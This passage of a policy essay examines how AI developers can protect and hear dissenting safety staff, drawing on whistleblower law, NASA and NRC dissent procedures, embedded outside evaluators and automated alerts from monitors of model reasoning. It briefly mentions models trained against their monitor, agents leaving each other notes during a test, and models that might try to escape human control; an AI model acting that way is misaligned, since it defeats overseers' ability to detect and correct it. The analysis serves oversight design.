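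A company can also investigate an employee for criticizing it and find a real breach. Suppose 30 percent of employees, critics or not, have broken an information rule, perhaps by copying a work file to a personal laptop. If the company investigates every critic but only one in 20 other employees, and dismisses everyone it catches, it will dismiss 30 percent of its critics and 1.5 percent of the others. Every dismissal would be for a real breach, but critics would be 20 times as likely to lose their jobs.

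SB 53 should help an employee in this position, because the test is whether the company would have dismissed her if she had not reported. A company that began searching her laptop because of her report would struggle to show that it would have. But she would first need evidence of why the search began. The three safety employees whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 could face this problem if they went to court.

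### Delay and getting the job back

Even a strong case can take years. Trevor Murray, a research analyst at the bank UBS, lost his job in 2012 after complaining that colleagues had pressed him to slant his reports. He sued under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, and a jury found in his favour in 2017. An appeals court overturned the verdict, but in 2024 the US Supreme Court reversed that decision, ruling that whistleblowers do not have to prove retaliatory intent. In 2025 the appeals court found a different error in the jury instructions and ordered a new trial.

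SB 53 lets an employee ask for a temporary court order while her case continues. The judge must consider whether refusing the order would deter her colleagues from speaking up. An appeal does not suspend the order. The order could get her back to work within weeks, before her next shares vest or her visa runs out. But the company can still discipline her for conduct unrelated to her claim, so an alleged breach of information rules could weaken this remedy too.

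Under the federal bill, an employee would first complain to the Department of Labor. If the department did not reach a final decision within 180 days, she could take the case to federal court and ask for a jury. If she won, she would get her job back with the seniority she would have had, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes her legal costs.

Whether a court counts shares as lost pay could matter more to her than the doubling, because most of her pay may be in shares. Suppose she was out of work for two years and lost $600,000 in salary and $8 million in shares. Doubling only the salary would give her $1.2 million, while doubling both would give her more than $17 million. Reinstatement is also difficult in a small research team. The company could give her back her job and salary while her manager found reasons to keep her away from sensitive models.

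### Does legal protection work?

Sarbanes-Oxley is the best-known warning that employees can still lose most cases under a law like SB 53. The 2002 law set a similar burden of proof for employees who report fraud at listed companies. In *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007), the law professor Richard Moberly studied more than 700 decisions from the law's first three years. Employees won 3.6 percent of the cases that Department of Labor investigators decided, and 6.5 percent of those that went on to the department's judges.

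Moberly found that officials read the law's requirements strictly and sometimes misapplied them. Many employees lost on questions such as whether they had complained in time or worked for a company the law covered, so the favourable burden of proof never helped them. Congress later fixed some of these problems by doubling the 90-day deadline for complaints and clarifying that the law covered subsidiaries of listed companies. SB 53's phrases "covered employee" and "catastrophic risk" could cause similar problems until courts interpret them.

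The law may have protected employees despite the low win rates. Employers with a weak case often settle before a ruling, and some of the complaints were probably unfounded. The figures also leave out any dismissals the law prevented.

With $8 million in shares at stake, the evaluator would report only if she valued the fix at more than $4.05 million. A 3.6 percent chance of recovering the whole loss would lower that threshold only to about $3.9 million. A 50 percent chance would lower it to $2.05 million, as would a law that halved her chance of being fired. A penalty that deters managers from retaliating could therefore help her as much as a much better chance in court. SB 53 does little to deter retaliation, since LawAI puts the state's fine for it at no more than $10,000, compared with up to $1 million for breaking the law's other rules.

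Other research suggests that employees report more when retaliation would cost them less. *The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing* (Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) compared states that raised unemployment benefits at different times and found that higher benefits, which reduce the cost of being dismissed, led to more workplace-safety complaints to the government. The effect may be weaker at AI developers, because unemployment benefits replace very little of a researcher's pay.

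Complaints may also improve a company's conduct even when the employee loses. Jaron Wilde (2017) used retaliation complaints under Sarbanes-Oxley to identify companies whose employees had alleged financial wrongdoing. These companies became less likely to misreport their accounts than similar companies, and the difference lasted at least two years. The allegations may have made managers more careful, though some managers may have been reacting to regulators or journalists who had noticed the same problems.

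This evidence comes mostly from industries with established regulators. California's Attorney General has no clear mandate to act on a danger that breaks no law, according to LawAI, and no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks. An employee who reports the training practice might keep her job but see the company continue it. AIWI's *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026) gives equal importance to legal protections and to an agency with the power to act. In the evaluator's inequality, legal protection reduces p and L, but D stays low without such an agency.

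### Trade secrets and bad faith

The strongest argument against broader protection is that reports could expose trade secrets. A frontier developer's training methods can be worth billions of dollars, and a rival or foreign government might learn them from a careless report. An employee may also misjudge how much an official needs to know. For example, she might send the whole training code to show that the company trains its model against its monitor, when a few pages would be enough.

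Limiting the recipients to managers and officials partly answers this objection. But agencies can leak information or be broken into, so they need secure ways to receive technical evidence. The EU Directive protects people who disclose a trade secret if they have reasonable grounds to believe the disclosure is necessary to reveal a breach. That condition gives employees a reason to send less.

The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives an employee immunity for confidentially disclosing a trade secret to an official or a lawyer if she does so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The evaluator does not suspect a violation, so this immunity does not cover her. SB 53 stops her employer from using a contract to block a protected report, but it does not mention immunity from a trade-secrets lawsuit. A law that protected reports of lawful dangers would also need to extend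 that immunity to them.

Companies also have reason to fear bad-faith complaints from employees who expect to lose their jobs for poor work. The reasonable-belief requirement should defeat many such claims, and a company with detailed records of an employee's poor work could meet its burden of proof. Even so, defending a case costs money, and a manager might keep an unsuitable employee to avoid one. Under the aviation law whose procedures the federal bill borrows, officials can order someone who brings a frivolous or bad-faith complaint to pay the employer's legal fees, but only up to $1,000.

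A larger penalty would deter more false claims, but it would also frighten honest employees who are unsure whether they can prove what they saw. Even an employee with bad motives may have found a real fault. Debevoise advises companies to take vague and inflammatory complaints seriously, because an otherwise baseless complaint can contain one legitimate concern.

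## Can a company make disagreement part of how it decides?

Legal protection helps an employee after her company has punished her for objecting. A company can also make objecting an ordinary part of the job by giving staff a right, or even a duty, to disagree formally. Government agencies have tried this for decades, and NASA strengthened its procedures for dissent after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia.

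### The requests for images of Columbia

About 82 seconds after the space shuttle Columbia took off on 16 January 2003, a piece of foam broke off its fuel tank and hit the left wing. Engineers could not tell from the launch film how much damage it had done, and several wanted the military to photograph the wing in orbit. The accident board's account, which Spaceflight Now reproduced, lists three requests for images and at least eight missed opportunities to discover the damage.

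Wald and Schwartz (2003) reported in *Shuttle Inquiry Uncovers Flaws in Communication* that the leader of the team managing the mission did not know about the three requests. NASA officially withdrew one informal request, and a top official at its headquarters turned down an offer of help from an Air Force surveillance agency. Four days into the mission, the engineer Rodney Rocha emailed to ask whether anyone had told the crew to inspect the wing, but he got no reply, according to *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight*. He later drafted an email calling the decision not to seek images "bordering on irresponsible", but did not send it because he did not want to bypass the chain of command. On 1 February, hot gas entered the damaged wing during re-entry and the shuttle broke up, killing all seven astronauts.

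Managers wanted evidence of serious damage before they would ask for images, but the engineers needed the images to get that evidence. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) criticised NASA for making its engineers prove that the shuttle was unsafe instead of requiring managers to show that it was safe. The images might have saved the crew. A later NASA study found that a rescue by another shuttle would have been difficult but possible if managers had learned of the damage early enough.

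### Technical staff outside the project

The board recommended that NASA set up a technical authority with power over safety requirements and any exceptions to them. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedules or costs. NASA eventually gave this role to engineering, safety and medical staff whose funding does not come from the project they oversee, so a project manager who dislikes an engineer's objection can no longer cut the engineer's budget.

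NASA also made disagreement more explicit. Under its rules, a member of a project team can agree with a decision, disagree but support it, or disagree and ask a higher level of management to review it. If the person chairing a meeting asks each member to choose one of these, someone with doubts has to either state them or openly claim to agree.

The new arrangement faced a test in June 2006, when NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both opposed launching the shuttle Discovery because foam could still come off part of the tank. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, heard their reasons and overruled them. They did not appeal, because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle. Discovery returned safely, though that does not prove Griffin was right. But he knew about the danger and who disagreed with him when he made the decision, whereas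 in 2003 the person in charge had not known about the requests.

Independence did not solve the technical problem. According to btw.media, an outside group judged that NASA had met the intent of 12 of the 15 recommendations due before it flew again. The first flight after the accident, in July 2005, still lost a large piece of foam from a different part of the tank.

### A right to an answer

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees the safety of nuclear plants, lets any employee or contractor file a "differing professional opinion" against an established agency position. A three-person panel reviews it, with one member chosen from names the employee proposes. A senior manager then decides, and the employee can appeal to the agency's top staff official. Under a separate procedure, an employee who disagrees with a draft document can refuse to endorse it and attach her reasons.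 NRC policy forbids retaliation for using either procedure.

In 2013 Michael Peck, a former chief inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, used the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's process for differing professional opinions to argue that the plant should close until its owner showed that it could withstand nearby earthquakes. A review panel disagreed with him, and the agency rejected his appeal more than a year after he filed. The process gave him a serious review but no power to halt the plant's operation. An evaluator with a week before an AI developer's release would need a much faster procedure.

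The NRC's policy has not removed the fear of using these procedures. A 2018 internal study of reprisal and chilling effects found that some employees who had raised differing views believed their careers had suffered, and that others had become reluctant to speak up. The findings mostly reflect employees' perceptions, so they cannot show how often managers retaliated.

The US State Department created its Dissent Channel in 1971, during the Vietnam War. American employees can use it to challenge foreign policy, but not to pursue personal grievances. Under its long-standing rules, the Secretary of State's policy planning staff must acknowledge a message within two working days and normally give a substantive reply within 30 to 60. The rules forbid retaliation, but in 1971 the Nixon administration removed Archer Blood, the consul general in Dhaka, from his post after he and his staff formally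 dissented from its policy on East Pakistan.

Diplomats reportedly sent only four or five messages through the State Department's Dissent Channel in a typical year, so the few that became famous are a poor guide to how the department treats the rest. In July 2021, 23 staff at the embassy in Kabul warned that the Afghan government could collapse soon after American troops left, and it fell the next month. In 2017, about 1,000 employees signed a dissent against President Trump's travel ban. The White House press secretary said they should "get with the program" or leave.

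Journalists learned of both messages, although the channel is supposed to be confidential. A dissent with a thousand signatures is hard to keep secret. At an AI developer, a leaked dissent could reveal how a model works as well as who objected. The company could limit what a leak reveals by keeping technical evidence in a restricted annex, as long as the people who must answer the dissent can read it.

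### Who should speak first

Most disagreements arise in meetings, long before anyone files a formal dissent. According to the Talmud, the lesser judges of the Sanhedrin gave their opinions first in capital cases, so that their seniors would not sway them. In *Information aggregation in debate*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2001) examined whether this is a good rule when experts care about their reputations.

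In one model of reputational herding, experts speak in turn and may echo the group to protect their reputations. An expert whose evidence is right 65 percent of the time will do so once the group's members are more than 65 percent sure.

If the most senior person speaks first, her juniors may not dare to disagree. But if several juniors speak first and agree, the seniors may keep their findings to themselves. The table shows how often two invented panels would reach the right verdict on a model that is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. It assumes that a reviewer whose evidence is evenly balanced goes with her own finding. In the last column, everyone writes down a finding before the discussion, and the panel then weighs all the findings.

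| Panel | Juniors first | Seniors first | Written first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two juniors (right 65% of the time) and one senior (70%) | 74% | 70% | 74% |
| Two juniors (right 60% of the time) and two seniors (67%) | 68% | 71% | 71% |

In the second panel, when the two juniors agree, everyone becomes 69 percent sure they are right, so each senior goes along with them. If both seniors found the opposite, their combined findings would outweigh the juniors', but neither senior knows what the other found.

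Ottaviani and Sørensen concluded that no speaking order is always best. With five or more experts of nearly equal ability, no order brings out all the relevant information, and replacing an expert with a better one can make herding worse. *Information aggregation and the order of speech*, a thesis that models two experts, found that having the senior expert speak first generally works better than having the junior one speak first, and that letting the experts choose when to speak works better still.

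Written judgements stop reviewers from copying each other, but reviewers may still share a strong belief from the start. Suppose five reviewers are each 90 percent sure that a model is safe because it passed earlier tests. Each then independently finds a danger using a method that is right 65 percent of the time. Each is still 83 percent sure, so all five write "safe", though their combined findings should have lowered that estimate to 29 percent. A company would learn more by asking each reviewer what she found and how far it changed her estimate.

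A company should also record minority views and the reasons for them. If an accident proves a dissenter right, the record stops her colleagues from forgetting that she objected. If she was wrong, they can still see whether her reasons were sensible. However, lawyers may demand the record after an accident, which gives managers a motive to keep it vague.

### Real and assigned objectors

A chair who hears no disagreement might ask someone to play devil's advocate by arguing the other side. In 2001, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues published two experiments that compared devil's advocates with people who sincerely disagreed.

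In *Improving Decision Making by Means of Dissent*, people who faced a sincere dissenter thought more about both sides of the question, while those who faced a devil's advocate mostly thought of more reasons for what they already believed. In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent*, groups with a sincere dissenter produced more and better solutions than groups with any of three kinds of devil's advocate, including one who the group knew really held the view he was arguing.

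These were short discussions among people with no careers at stake, and the researchers measured thoughts and solutions rather than whether anyone caught a dangerous mistake. Earlier experiments found that a devil's advocate can improve decisions compared with following an expert's plan. So an assigned objector may be better than none, but the role can become a ritual. If the same person objects at every release meeting because it is her job, her colleagues will learn to wait for her to finish instead of considering what she says.

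Written judgements can also help the chair see before the meeting who really has doubts. If one of eight reviewers thinks the model is dangerous, she is a better choice to argue that case than a colleague who would have to invent it.

### Who can stop a release

Under an arrangement like NASA's, the evaluator with the altered logs would get her budget, appraisals and promotions from someone with no responsibility for the release date. Published safety frameworks leave much of this unspecified. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and do not make clear who makes the final decision or who has a veto.

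A safety team with a permanent veto has reason to block too many releases if it takes the blame for accidents but gets no credit for good products. A temporary veto would cause less delay. Suppose any of ten evaluators can pause a release for 48 hours, after which a named executive must either stop it or explain in writing why it should go ahead. If each evaluator has an independent 5 percent chance of raising a false alarm about any given release, about 40 percent of releases will face a needless pause. With 12 releases a year, the company would lose about ten days. That delay would probably be acceptable, although two days may be too short to investigate a subtle fault.

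### Outsiders inside the company

An outside evaluator who works inside a developer does not depend on its managers for promotion. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like access", and OpenAI's Sam Altman soon promised the same. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for such access on practical grounds, pointing out that tests of a finished model could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development.

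In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving this access to a team from METR. On 16 November, OpenAI announced a narrower programme with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a non-profit research lab) and Goodfire (a company that studies the inner workings of AI models). The table compares some of the terms.

| Evaluator | Access | Limits on what it can publish |
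|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Employee-like | Anthropic can redact non-public information |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with access to selected models, training data and staff | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, and must confirm what employees said unless Apollo can establish it independently |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected tests | OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce can publish no results about internal-only models |

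Transluce acknowledges in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the programme but argued that it falls short of Altman's promise. OpenAI told critics that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

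The restrictions on conversations matter most to an employee with something to report. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. So the evaluator with the altered logs could not consult Apollo's team in confidence. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. She thinks conversations with employees help outsiders find their blind spots. The rules may protect secrets, which OpenAI has particular reason to worry about after dismissing three safety employees in a dispute over contact with outsiders.

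If the assessors rechecked the raw records themselves, they might still find the missing lines without the evaluator having to risk telling them. Transluce will also send its complete findings to the safety committee of OpenAI's board, so the findings do not have to pass through the executives who want to release the model.

METR's work at Anthropic shows that an outsider can disagree with the company in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed an early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The terms of an earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), allowed Anthropic to veto publication,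 though it made no redactions.

Readers still have to take much of METR's judgement on trust. Anthropic redacted METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), removing most of the evidence METR had found most informative because, it said, that evidence could help rival developers. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. Even with full access, two honest evaluators could reach opposite conclusions.

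Outsiders can also become too close to the company they assess, which economists call capture. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers no, arguing that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it gives them. He also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. METR deserves credit for disclosing this, but an accountant with such ties might have to decline the audit.

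Career concerns can make capture worse. An evaluator who hopes to work for the developer has a reason to write a mild report, and so does an organisation that wants the company to invite it back. Anthropic's criteria exclude evaluators who own shares in the company or depend on it financially, and Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI for its work. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods among its protocols. Even with these safeguards, the company can still end the arrangement. An evaluator would be more secure if a regulator chose her and the company could not remove her.

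### Alerts that do not wait for a report

A company can also rely less on people being willing to speak up. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI began connecting software that monitors its models' reasoning and actions to a system that alerts staff. OpenAI aims to notify security and research teams within 30 minutes after the software flags worrying behaviour. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If the teams cannot show within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company is also working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers.

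The new rule reverses the burden of proof that the Columbia engineers faced. In June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff advised that a test could continue even though they knew its agents were leaving each other notes. Under the new rule, they would have to show that an alert was false to keep the test running. The rule also protects the person on call, because a colleague who loses results to a pause can blame the rule rather than that person.

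Automatic alerts still depend on human discretion, but it moves from the employee who sees the behaviour to whoever decides what the software should flag. Suppose a company monitors 10,000 runs a day, ten of which are seriously dangerous. At a sensitive setting, the software flags nine of the ten, along with 2 percent of the harmless runs. Staff then get about 209 alerts a day, which take about 104 hours to check at half an hour each. At a stricter setting, the software flags six dangerous runs and 0.1 percent of the harmless ones, producing about 16 alerts, which one person can check in a working day.

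The stricter setting misses three more dangerous runs every day, so the company knows less than before, even though nobody has hidden a bad result or ignored a colleague's warning. The person who chose the setting may have been trying to spare her team exhaustion, or she may have been under pressure to stop the alerts from delaying a release. An executive who saw only the number of alerts could not tell whether it fell because of the new setting or because the model's behaviour had improved.

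A company should therefore treat a change to the setting like any other safety decision, with written reasons and approval from someone who is not responsible for the release date. Staff should also check a random sample of the runs the software did not flag. If they checked 500 a day at the stricter setting, they would find about one missed dangerous run every five days.
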